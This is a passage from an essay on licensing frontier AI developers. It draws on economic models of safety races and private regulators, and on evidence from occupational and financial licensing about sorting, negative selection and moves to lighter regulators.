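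Developers must also be able to see whether a rival is keeping its word. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily. Both face a growing risk of disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by departing from it) and restraint is not. If the risk is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

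Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide a new model before releasing it, because the firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Auditing unreleased models could therefore help committed developers keep their promises to one another, as well as help the regulator identify opportunists. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their profits, and note that restraint would be easier for firms that also cared about harm to society. But they consider only two firms and take the pace of safety research as given.

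### Private regulators

Governments may lack the staff to check AI companies themselves. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose that the government set the outcomes AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate, and require each company to buy oversight from a private regulator. The government would oversee the private regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. This differs from self-regulation because the industry doesn't choose the goals. Some AI bills would license bodies of this kind, called independent verification organisations.

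The government now has to work out which regulators are careful as well as which developers are committed. Clark and Hadfield cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning and private certification of medical devices as a more hopeful case.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to include careful and lax private regulators. A careful regulator pays for skilled staff and good tools, and in the paper's main example it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A lax regulator saves the money and catches nobody. Companies know which kind of regulator they have before deciding how to behave, and in the cases that matter most they work safely only under a careful one.

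Suppose careful inspection costs a private regulator $1 million more per developer, and the government offers $1.2 million, the same ratio as in the paper. The table shows what each regulator gains once companies have adjusted their behaviour.

| Government payment | Careful regulator ($m) | Lax regulator ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0 |
| Same sum to every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1.0 | 0 |
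| Sum withdrawn if the regulator missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

The government pays the bounty only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. That looks efficient, but a careful regulator makes its companies behave safely and so earns nothing. It becomes lax, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty gives regulators a reason to exaggerate or invent violations.

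They recommend the last scheme in the table, which they call a vigilant incentive. It works if the payment exceeds the extra cost of care. If lax regulators would catch some unsafe companies by luck, the payment has to be a little higher. For example, with a 30% catch rate, it must be at least $1.1 million instead of $1 million.

Vigilant payments do not keep every regulator careful. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a careful regulator catches both competing companies only 36% of the time, so it keeps $0.43 million on average and loses money. Keeping it careful would take a payment of about $2.8 million. Companies may also become safe out of habit. Regulators then grow lax without losing money, and unsafe work returns.

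In the model, a government inspector that is always careful prevents more unsafe work than the market of private regulators. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market under uncertainty, because private regulators stop inspecting where inspection doesn't change behaviour, while the government inspector also slows down projects whose risks are worth taking. This advantage shrinks when the harm falls on outsiders. When they added harm to society equal to 20% of the benefits of getting the technology sooner, over-regulation stopped being an important concern and larger payments became worthwhile. For the dangers that motivate frontier licensing, the always careful inspector therefore looks better than in their main comparison.

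The scheme also depends on the government finding unsafe companies that a private regulator missed, so the government still needs its own inspectors. The model assigns companies to regulators instead of letting them choose. If they can choose, they can avoid strict oversight by picking a lax private regulator, which is easier than moving to a jurisdiction with lighter rules.

Suppose approval from a lax regulator costs any developer $10 million, while approval from a careful one costs a committed developer $40 million and an opportunist $100 million. If both approvals lead to the same licence, everyone goes to the lax regulator. A committed developer chooses the careful one only if its approval is worth over $30 million more, and an opportunist only if it is worth over $90 million more. The government could try to make the careful regulator's approval worth between $30 million and $90 million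 more by publishing each regulator's record of missed violations, so that customers and insurers trust careful regulators more. Otherwise private regulators have reason to compete on leniency. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more for a regulator that will judge them favourably, but they leave that out of their model, along with bribery and other collusion.

### Licensing only the firms that use the model

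Regulators could also license the firms that adapt general-purpose models for hospitals, banks or schools without regulating the models' makers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of the model, a general developer brings the technology to safety level β₀, and a specialist firm then raises it to β₁. Revenue rises with final safety, and the two firms share it. Each pays for its own work, which costs the square of the improvement it makes. Suppose revenue is 2β₁ and they split it equally.

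| Minimum safety level | Developer's level β₀ | Final level β₁ | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With no rule, the developer invests because the specialist would add only 0.5 to whatever level of safety the developer reached. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.9, the developer can invest nothing and still collect half the revenue from a product at that level, which is less safe than the product was without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 that applies only to the specialist has this effect, while one below 0.75 changes nothing.

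Minimum safety requirements for both firms raise safety and leave both better off. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in, so each does too little without a rule. A binding rule assures each firm that the other will do more. Some developers might therefore support a licence out of self-interest, so support does not show that a developer is committed to safety.

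The general developer in this model behaves like an opportunist, since it stops safety work as soon as someone else has to do it, which a committed developer would not do. But the model has no hidden types, and the regulator can measure safety exactly. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which may not be true when the harm falls on other people.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a model with one provider and several competing specialist firms, where safety work means collecting more training data and each accident costs the specialist firms money. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees do not capture all the benefit. A minimum standard for either the provider or the specialist firms raises investment,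 though a strict one lowers profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of competition among specialist firms. The backfiring result is therefore a reason to check who would cut back when a rule binds only one firm in the chain, not a general argument against regulating specialists. Tsoy's more reassuring result covers faults that embarrass the firm using the model, such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks.

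## Natural experiments in occupational licensing

The theory of licensing depends on how much a requirement burdens each type of applicant. Nobody has measured this for AI developers, but economists have come closer for workers. About a quarter of American employees need a government licence to do their jobs, nearly five times the share in 1950, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*. States set most of the requirements and change them at different times, so researchers can observe who stops applying when a licence becomes harder to get, and whether the service improves.

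### How the comparisons work

Suppose one state starts requiring an extra year of study and its neighbour does not. Over the same period, new applicants fall from 1,000 to 800 in the first state and from 1,000 to 950 in the second. The usual method, difference-in-differences, estimates that the rule reduced applicants by 150, which is the fall of 200 minus the 50 that the first state would presumably have lost anyway. With many states and years, a regression does the same by removing lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year.

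The result concerns people who apply under one rule but not the other. States kept some kind of licence in teaching and accountancy throughout, so the studies of those professions do not show what would happen without one.

The method fails if a state tightens its rules because its applicants are already getting worse. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* that the timing of rule changes for American teachers was close to random. Some states worried about weak teachers raised requirements to keep out poor candidates, while others with the same worry cut them to attract good ones. Around 2001, when a federal law required every state to employ "highly qualified" teachers, North Dakota tightened its rules sharply and Florida loosened them.

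### Able applicants who stay away

Between October 1989 and August 1993, about 12,500 doctors arrived in Israel from the former Soviet Union, nearly doubling the country's potential supply of doctors. The health ministry assigned those with more than 20 years' experience to six months of work under observation, after which a licence was almost certain. The others had to pass an exam. Because doctors could not choose their route, *Doctors without Borders* (Kugler and Sauer, 2005) used the cut-off to study 731 of them. Of the doctors assigned to observation, 89% got a licence, compared with 73% of those who faced the exam.

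Licensed doctors earned about 1,160 shekels a month more than comparable unlicensed ones. But a licence raised a doctor's earnings by about 1,640 shekels a month, as estimated from the jump in licences at the cut-off. If both figures are right, the licensed doctors would have earned about 480 shekels a month less than the unlicensed ones had nobody held a licence. Economists call this negative selection, because the doctors with the best prospects in other work were the ones who did not relicense.

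Kugler and Sauer explain this with a model in which more able doctors find studying easier but give up more by spending time on it. In the invented figures below, a doctor who relicenses spends the first of two periods doing so and can work in medicine in the second.

| Doctor | Earnings in other work, per period | Earnings as a doctor | Cost of studying | Gain from relicensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
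| Less able | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 − 30 − 2 × 30 = 10 |
| More able | 50 | 110 | 15 | 110 − 15 − 2 × 50 = −5 |

The abler doctor can study for a licence at half the cost but still doesn't seek one, because the lost earnings outweigh the saving. Once those earnings are counted, the requirement costs the better type more, which violates the single-crossing condition.

The estimate of 1,640 shekels has a standard error of about 700, so on its own it does not rule out a true effect of 1,160 and no selection, though a second method, which compares doctors at different points in the earnings distribution, also indicates negative selection throughout that distribution. The argument also assumes that doctors who got a licence only because of the easier route gained about as much from it as licensed doctors in general. Kugler and Sauer have no data on patients and infer medical quality from what doctors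 could earn elsewhere.

Accountancy offers a larger test. Starting in the 1980s, American states raised the education required of Certified Public Accountants (CPAs) from 120 credit hours to 150, in effect from four years of university to five. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, counted first-time exam candidates at each university from 1984 to 2004 and found that the rule cut their number by about 15%. The number who passed all four parts in one sitting fell by 10% and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, but the difference between these two declines could easily be due to chance.

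Losing the weakest candidates did little for the profession, because people who fail the exam do not become CPAs, but losing the strongest reduced the number of good accountants. A state board that watched only the pass rate would have missed this. In the raw averages, the share of candidates passing everything rose from 16% to 17% under the rule, while the number who did so per university fell from 3.75 to 2.87 at each sitting. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it judged a licence by its pass rate.

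The number of candidates also rose by 21% in the year before the rule took effect, as people hurried to beat the deadline. AI developers would have a similar reason to train or release models just before a licensing law began.

Barrios then used the online résumés of about 17,600 CPAs in 11 states to test whether the rule had produced better accountants. Accountants who qualified under the rule waited as long for promotion as others of the same gender who started work in the same year, stayed as long with their employers, and left public accounting at similar rates. Résumés are voluntary and contain mistakes, and promotion is an imperfect measure of how well someone audits. But the data can detect some differences, since accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster.

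One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the rule required little beyond extra time. Most states did not demand more accounting or business courses, and candidates could fill the extra 30 hours with a second major or a non-degree programme.

The extra year also cost money. In *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, Sutherland (2023) reports that entry fell 13% more among minority candidates than among others, and attributes the gap to parents' income and the availability of financial aid. The requirement kept out people who lacked money, not necessarily ability, just as an expensive AI licence could price out small developers who are committed to safety.

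More recent work suggests that specialised requirements can also make it harder for the people who meet them to leave the occupation. In a March 2026 working paper described by Chicago Booth, Le and Shah found that accountants who had to take more accounting-specific courses moved more often between accounting jobs and much less often to other work. They also earned less than accountants with fewer such requirements, which Le and Shah attribute to weaker bargaining power. At least half of the states are now creating routes to the licence that replace some credits with experience.

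### What teacher tests and course requirements select

A test can keep out people who lack the skill it measures, but it can also put off able people who have attractive alternatives and fail some good applicants by mistake. Angrist and Guryan (2007) describe these effects in *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality* and compare American school districts in four national surveys between 1987 and 2000, as more states made tests compulsory. State testing laws raised teachers' pay by 3% to 5%, which is consistent with fewer people applying. The laws had no clear effect on the quality of new teachers, measured mainly by the average admission-test scores of the colleges they had attended.

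The test may have been too easy to matter, since about 87% of candidates passed the most widely used one. Angrist and Guryan calculated that rejecting the other 13% would raise the average score by about 6 points if no good candidates were put off, and that a tougher standard would raise it by about 14. In some samples, their estimates cannot exclude the smaller gain. A compulsory subject test was associated with a rise of about 7 points (standard error 4) among teachers with less than four years' experience, but the estimate for first-year teachers was slightly negative. The clearest change in who taught was a fall of about 2 percentage points in the share of new teachers who were Hispanic, from a base of roughly 5%. Hispanic candidates score markedly lower on the test.

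A stricter licence may also remove the weakest teachers while discouraging the strongest, leaving average teacher quality unchanged. Larsen and colleagues therefore examined the whole distribution, using data on 26,280 teachers and a record of 37 kinds of state requirement from 1991 to 2007. They combined the requirements into one index, which gives academic coursework the most weight.

A rise of one standard deviation in the index raised the bottom tenth percentile of secondary teachers by 0.14 standard deviations. The average did not change significantly. The estimate for the top tenth percentile was negative, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.06. Elementary teachers showed no reliable change, and schools with many poor or minority pupils did not measurably lose out.

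Academic coursework rules had this effect, but tests, teaching-methods courses and background checks made no robust difference to the distribution, which fits the finding by Angrist and Guryan. The effect of coursework rules may partly reflect how Larsen and colleagues measure quality. They use the selectivity of a teacher's college, and graduates of selective colleges may find academic courses easier to complete. The result shows that an academic requirement selects for academic background, but not whether pupils learned more. Research on the link between teachers' academic background and pupils' learning is mixed.

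*Teacher Shortages*, from the think tank Archbridge Institute, reports that tougher testing standards for teachers cut enrolments in teacher training and the number of new licences, with little sign of better student outcomes.

Larsen and colleagues also summarise two studies of what happens after entry. Kraft and colleagues found that rules from 2011 to 2016 that gave more weight to evaluations of working teachers raised the lower end of quality among new recruits. Applicants seem to have considered later scrutiny when deciding whether to enter. Bruhn and colleagues followed teachers who left charter schools in Massachusetts, where they had not needed a full licence. The better teachers tended to move to ordinary public schools, which require one, while the weaker ones tended to give up teaching. This may be because a licence is worth getting only for someone who has found out that they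 are good at the job.

That second pattern is close to a menu of licences used in sequence. A light licence would let a start-up learn about itself under real conditions before it faced the cost of the heavy licence.

### Whether the public gains

The best evidence that licensing can improve a service comes from childbirth. In the early twentieth century many American women gave birth at home with a midwife, and many midwives had little formal training. States and cities began to require licences at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared places before and after licensing, and found that it cut deaths among mothers by 7% to 8%. It may also have reduced infant deaths slightly.

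Deaths are a far better measure than promotions or college scores, because they are the harm the licence was meant to prevent. The comparison is still valid only if other improvements in medical care did not arrive at the same time and in the same places as the laws. Licensing may also have taught existing midwives to be safer rather than excluding dangerous ones, and only exclusion counts as sorting.

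Evidence that licensing improves quality is weaker for other services. A study by Kleiner and Kudrle, as described by Angrist and Guryan, found that people in American states with strict rules for dentists had no better dental health than people elsewhere, although dentists in the strict states earned and charged more. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), studied a large online platform for home-improvement work. Customers paid more attention to reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. States with stricter rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers there were no more satisfied.

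Customer satisfaction, however, is a poor guide to hidden danger. A householder can rate an electrician's punctuality but not the wiring behind the wall. An AI company's customers are similarly ill-placed to judge catastrophic risks, so their indifference to a licence would not show that it was useless.

Kleiner and Soltas studied many American occupations and estimated that licensing causes a net loss of about 12% of the total value an occupation creates for workers and customers. Customers valued licensed workers more, which made up for most of the higher prices, but higher wages repaid workers for only part of the cost of the required training. The estimate comes from occupations that some states license and others do not, so it is weak evidence about surgeons or airline pilots, whom every state would regulate, or about AI models that could cause mass harm.

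### What a licence tells other people

A licence can be useful to employers and customers if it reveals something they could not otherwise see. Some of the immigrant doctors in Israel held a licence without working as physicians, which allows a rough check. Kugler and Sauer found no significant pay advantage for them, so other employers did not seem to treat the licence as a sign of talent, though this simple comparison cannot establish cause. In accountancy, Chicago Booth reports that the extra year of study did not improve employers' perceptions of CPAs. It did not reduce misconduct either, which is the closest measure in these studies of how people behave when nobody is watching.

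Blair and Chung found in *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing* (2018) that Black men gained most in pay from licences in occupations that bar people with felony convictions. An employer that cannot see an applicant's criminal record may guess it from race, and such a licence shows that the applicant has no felony conviction. Since workers choose whether to seek a licence, some of the difference in pay may reflect differences between those who seek one and those who don't.

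The licence in this case conveys one fact about past conduct that the authority can verify. An AI licence could similarly certify that a developer had not broken an earlier safety undertaking or falsified a test result. Customers and insurers would learn more about the developer's commitment from that than from completed paperwork. But they would learn nothing about a new company with no record, and an opportunist that had never been caught would hold the same licence as a committed developer.

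### When a hurdle removes the wrong applicants

Licensing requirements worked best where meeting them was part of doing the job well. Midwives had to learn how to deliver babies, and secondary teachers had to study academic subjects. The 150-hour rule for accountants, which accepted almost any course, shrank the profession without improving it. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the requirements that worked would be a duty to run demanding tests on each new model, rather than to hold a general management certificate.

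Time was the costliest ingredient for able people, because they could earn more elsewhere. Better alternatives can also keep committed developers away, even if compliance itself is cheaper for them. In the running example, compliance costs a committed developer $40 million and an opportunist $100 million. Let each earn $150 million with a licence, but let them have different alternatives. The committed developer could earn $115 million without one, perhaps because hospitals and banks pay well for its careful work on smaller models, while the opportunist could earn only $40 million. In millions of dollars, their gains from applying are:

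- Committed developer: 150 − 40 − 115 = −5
- Opportunist: 150 − 100 − 40 = 10

Only the opportunist applies. A regulator that compared compliance costs alone would have expected the reverse.

Occupational studies mostly measure talent, which tends to raise a person's earnings in every line of work. Commitment to safety may not raise a company's earnings anywhere, so these studies cannot show which type of developer has the better alternative to a licence. If lightly regulated countries offer good profits to developers that cut corners, opportunists have the better alternative and the licence sorts correctly. Negative selection is a real risk if the rewards outside the licence go to reliable firms. A regulator would have to look at the actual alternatives, such as unlicensed uses at home and access to customers from abroad, before deciding how heavy to make the duties.

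### From individuals to a few very large firms

These studies draw on hundreds or thousands of people, while only a few companies develop frontier models. A tenth percentile is meaningless among six firms, and one firm's departure could change the whole market. An AI authority therefore cannot rely on average effects as a state teaching board might. But it can examine each applicant much more closely than a board that licenses thousands of teachers, so it has less need for a crude entry requirement.

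Licensing also affects companies and individuals differently. A doctor preparing for an exam gives up other work, whereas a developer assigns the paperwork to staff and carries on. A company loses earnings mainly when the licence delays a release. That loss depends on how profitable the model would have been, so it is the same for a committed developer and an opportunist with equally good products.

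Accountants are the closest parallel to AI developers among the professions. The audited company pays the accountant, but investors who did not choose the audit rely on it, much as the public relies on an AI developer's safety work. Raising the entry requirement did not make accountants behave better. The finding about evaluations of working teachers is more encouraging for regulating companies, whose leaders and finances can change after a licence is granted.

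The evidence applies most directly to the individuals inside a licensing scheme. If a law allowed only people with a new one-year qualification to test frontier models, the engineers with the best alternatives would be the most likely to stay away, and a small developer would struggle to hire the rest. A period of supervised work, like the one Israel offered its experienced immigrant doctors, would burden them less. But supervisors would need to be able to refuse approval to anyone who did the work badly, whereas in Israel approval was almost automatic.

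## Financial licensing and moves to lighter regulators

Studies of teachers and accountants mostly look at who enters a licensed profession, while studies of American finance also follow licence holders after they break the rules. The United States divides financial supervision among federal agencies, the states and industry bodies, and many firms and individuals can choose among them, so researchers can observe what happens when one regulator is stricter than another.

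### Licensed advisers who offend again

American financial advisers must register before they can deal with clients, and most must pass exams. Anyone can look up an adviser's record for free on BrokerCheck, a website run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counted only six of the 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including settlements with customers, penalties from regulators and dismissals after allegations. On that measure, 7.3% of advisers had a misconduct record, and about 0.6% committed misconduct in any given year.

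A settlement does not prove wrongdoing, because a firm may pay to end a weak complaint. But the cases are too concentrated among the same advisers to be explained by chance. Among current advisers with a record, 38% had at least two offences, whereas fewer than 7% would have if misconduct were random. Malpractice among American doctors is about as frequent but much more widely spread, with more than half of doctors facing a case at some point. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, even after Egan and colleagues controlled for differences between firms, counties and years. The chance of another offence was 11% in the year after the last one and still 1.5% nine years later.

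If 7.3% of advisers have a record and they are five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, they commit roughly 36% of new offences, so banning them all would prevent at most that share. The other offences come from advisers with clean records, whom a check on past conduct cannot identify. A ban would also remove about 97 people who would not have offended that year for every three who would.

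Employers do react to misconduct. In the year after an offence, 48% of offenders left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of the offenders who left found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% among leavers with no recent offence. About three-quarters of offenders were therefore still working as advisers a year later.

Their new employers were usually smaller and less prestigious, and paid nearly $15,000 a year less. These firms already employed more advisers with misconduct records, and firms that hired many offenders were less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct. The labour market thus partly sorts advisers by conduct, but offenders end up at firms where they can carry on.

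Customers could avoid those firms by checking advisers' misconduct records on BrokerCheck, but Matvos and Seru (2019) argue in *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* that less sophisticated customers don't know the records exist or cannot interpret them. Misconduct is more common at firms that serve ordinary households than at those that serve institutions. At UBS Financial Services, which advises households, about one adviser in seven had a misconduct record, compared with one in seventy at its affiliate UBS Securities.

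Publicity helped a little. After the 2016 paper named the 20 firms with the highest rates of misconduct, the share of their advisers with a misconduct record fell from 12.3% to 11%, Egan said in a 2024 interview with the American Economic Association, *Service quality in the financial advisory industry*. The next 20 firms, which the paper had not named, showed no real change. Part of the fall may be due to offenders moving elsewhere, since one of the named firms said it was getting rid of repeat offenders, and many dismissed advisers find work at another firm.

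A public list of AI developers' breaches would probably have a similar weakness, so an authority that wants a bad record to have consequences would have to impose them itself, for example by refusing to renew the developer's licence.

### What an ethics exam changed

An exam can also affect conduct after people are licensed. The Series 66 exam, which qualifies people to give investment advice, devoted 80% of its questions to rules and ethics until 2010, when the share fell to 50% to make room for technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions of the exam but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the older version were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. At an average rate of 0.6% a year, that would mean about 1.5 fewer offenders per 1,000 advisers each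 year.

Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam changed advisers' view of acceptable conduct, and that differences in who took it do not fully explain the result. The MIT Sloan article *Can ethics be taught?* by Walsh reports that the gap also appeared for fraud and theft, which nobody needs an exam to recognise as wrong. Learning more rules from the older exam would therefore not fully explain the gap.

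The exam had the most effect on the least experienced advisers. *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) reports that it had little or no effect on those who had already committed misconduct as brokers. It often made no difference at firms where misconduct was common. The exam therefore seems to have trained newcomers, but it did not keep out or reform the people a screen would most need to stop.

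Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely, by a modest 6.5%, to leave firms that later had major scandals. At Wells Fargo, where staff had opened millions of fake accounts, these advisers were the most likely to leave after the news broke. An AI regulator could reasonably treat a series of resignations from a developer's safety team as a reason to inspect, but not as proof of a breach.

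### The same rules under a weaker supervisor

A lenient regulator may make its licence holders behave worse, or it may attract people who would have behaved badly anywhere. These effects are hard to separate when people choose their regulator. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform, offers a way to separate them because it moved some firms without giving them a choice. In 2012 it transferred firms managing between $25 million and $100 million from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state regulators, mainly to free SEC staff to oversee hedge funds. The firms' legal duties to clients stayed the same.

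Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared 2,089 firms that left SEC oversight with 4,683 that stayed, all managing less than $1 billion. On average, 1.07% of their advisers received a customer complaint each year. After the move, the rate at the firms that left rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. Customers more often alleged that advisers had misrepresented investments or failed to put clients' interests first, though allegations of outright fraud did not clearly increase.

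Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose most in states whose regulators had the fewest staff, the slowest budget growth and the lowest pay, and at offices far from the regulator. The opposite pattern would be expected if complaints had risen because regulation improved and state officials encouraged customers to come forward. The increase was also concentrated among firms whose clients were mostly not wealthy. Those clients were the least likely to have noticed the change, which makes it less likely that complaints rose because customers became more watchful to make up for weaker supervision.

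Within the same firm, the extra complaints were mainly against advisers who had already received complaints before the move. Their annual complaint rate was about three percentage points higher than expected from the trend at other firms, while the rate for colleagues without earlier complaints hardly changed. Opportunists would behave this way, taking less care under a weaker regulator. Most advisers behaved much as before, which suggests that either their own standards or their employers' rules mattered more than the regulator.

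The size of the effect is open to dispute. A 2017 draft by Charoenwong and colleagues estimated the increase at 60%, and the published paper at 30% to 40%. Reuter (2018), in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, was inclined to accept that state resources mattered, but pointed out that even a large proportional rise in such a rare event is small in absolute terms. Reuter also objected that many of the comparison firms were much larger than those that moved. When the published paper limits the comparison to firms managing under $300 million, its firm-level estimate shrinks by about a third but remains statistically significant. Some of the gap could also come from the SEC supervising its remaining firms better after thousands of others moved.

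Bank supervision allows a more direct comparison, because federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the two sets of ratings. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who reversed some of this by upgrading more often. The law set the schedule, so the gap could not come from banks choosing when to face each examiner.

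The federal examiners did more than judge the same risks more harshly. Banks reported more bad loans and lower returns when federal examiners were in charge, and leniency by state examiners predicted severe distress later. A bank's rating therefore depended partly on which agency's turn it was to examine it. A developer's licence would have the same problem if several authorities or private assessors applied one standard with different rigour.

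It is less clear why the states were more lenient. A 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of the difference to industry influence over regulators. The 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that state examiners hoped for jobs in banking, and pointed instead to concern for the local economy and differences in staff and funding. CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, sent formal comments on the draft. Two of the four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks at the time, and Federal Reserve examiners were among the supervisors being compared.

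### Brokers who leave and carry on

Brokers can respond to a strict regulator by selling financial products under another one. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, traced people who left the brokerage industry and found that a little over a third remained under at least one other regulator. Brokers were significantly more likely to move to another regulator after serious misconduct. Those who did so ended up disproportionately in insurance, which each state regulates separately, and were more likely than others who left the industry to commit misconduct later.

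In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules meant to push brokers with bad records out of the industry. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025) found in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* that thousands of high-risk brokers left its supervision, but 98% of them are now registered with state regulators to sell insurance. Brokers who had committed misconduct under FINRA continued to offend at higher rates in insurance.

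The proposals would have looked successful in FINRA's own statistics, because the brokers it worried about were gone. The 98% figure may overstate how many moved in response, since some probably already held an insurance licence. Even so, FINRA could not stop those brokers from continuing to use it.

State insurance regulation may also be lenient for political reasons. Honigsberg and colleagues found that more than one in ten of the state legislators who oversee it sell insurance or used to. They warn that federal rules against misconduct could push the worst advisers into poorly regulated state regimes. This resembles the theoretical case of an opportunist that takes its outside option and keeps causing harm.

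### Banks that change their charter

A bank's charter is its licence to operate, and the choice of charter determines who supervises it. In *Is Three a Crowd?*, Rosen (2003) studied why American banks switch among three federal supervisors: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In a paper from the Comptroller's office, Whalen (2002) described a long-running disagreement over whether the freedom to switch makes supervisors more efficient or leads them to compete by being lax.

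Rosen found evidence that switching regulators had benefits. Supervisors appeared to specialise, so a bank changing its strategy could perform better by moving to one better suited to its new business. Banks could also escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and discouraged changes that would make more work for them. An AI developer might similarly have good reason to move from an assessor that knows chatbots to one that knows medical software.

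Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found more cause for concern. Banks got better ratings after changing charters, and the effect was large whether they moved to a national or a state charter. Because banks might switch just when their business is improving, Rezende used differences in the fees that chartering authorities charge. These differences can lead a bank to switch without making it any safer, so a change in rating after such a switch probably comes from the new supervisor.

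Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, so their ratings were probably too generous. Rezende concludes that banks can get better ratings by switching.

Rosen and Rezende could both be right. A bank that takes more risk can earn more in normal years and still be more likely to fail, so better performance after a move does not show that the move was harmless. Some banks may switch for the benefits Rosen describes while others shop for ratings. A regulator needs a way to allow the first group to switch and stop the second.

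In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act restricts a bank from switching charters if it is troubled when it applies, as the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* sets out. For example, a state bank under a final enforcement action by a state attorney general generally cannot become a national bank. A bank that appears healthy can still switch, so the rule does little about problems examiners have not yet found.

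### When leaving undoes the screen

A licensing screen fails most easily when licence holders can leave without losing their customers. A bank that changes its charter keeps its depositors, and a broker who moves into insurance can offer annuities to the same households. Leaving is much more expensive for firms whose customers would not follow them.

Letting brokers take clients with them to a new employer can improve conduct. Charoenwong and colleagues cite research by Clifford and Gerken, who found that complaints fell by 0.29 percentage points when brokerage firms allowed this. A broker who expects to keep a client for decades has more reason to treat the client well. But these brokers stay under the same regulator, so the improvement does not depend on escaping supervision.

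Records also have to follow the licence holder, and somebody has to act on them. BrokerCheck makes records public and easy to find, yet firms still hired offenders. For an AI licence, the record should cover owners and executives as well as the company, because founders can close one firm and open another. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was about 50% more likely at firms where an owner or executive had been disciplined, after allowing for size, location and other differences.

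Funding can also discourage strictness. An authority that depends on fees from the banks it supervises loses income if strict supervision makes them leave. But the studies of state regulators suggest that even without this conflict of interest, regulators can be lenient because they are worried about local jobs or have too little staff and money. An AI authority with a fixed public budget would not lose income when developers leave, but it could still have too few testers to be strict.

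### Whether AI developers could do the same

Financial firms in these studies mostly changed regulators without leaving the country. An AI developer that moves abroad may lose more, depending on whom the licence covers.

| Move | Customers the mover keeps | What happens to its record |
|---|---|---|
| Broker moves into insurance | Many | Separate state regulators may not use it |
| Bank changes charter | All | Serious enforcement action can block the move |
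| AI developer moves abroad; licence covers only companies based in the country | All | Follows only if governments cooperate |
| AI developer moves abroad; licence covers everyone selling in the country | Only those in other countries | Waits for the developer if it returns |
| AI developer changes to another approved private assessor | All | Follows only if assessors must share it |

An AI developer changing its private assessor is the closest parallel to a bank changing its charter, since neither loses business by switching. A government that approves several assessors could require each to pass a departing developer's files to the new assessor and to report any developer that leaves during an investigation. Moving abroad is less like the financial cases if developers need the licence to sell in a large market, such as the United States or the European Union, because they would still need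 it after they moved.

The need for computing power may also keep developers from moving to lighter regulators, because the most capable models need very large data centres, which relatively few countries have. But a developer can register in one country and rent computers in another, so this constraint works only if the licence covers the use of the data centre, as in Smith's proposal for licensing each stage. A company could also train its model abroad if a foreign government offered the chips and electricity.

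Losing access to a market does not deter a developer that gives its model away or uses it only for its own research. Financial regulators face less of this problem, because a dishonest adviser has to find clients to cheat.

### AI products held back from the European Union

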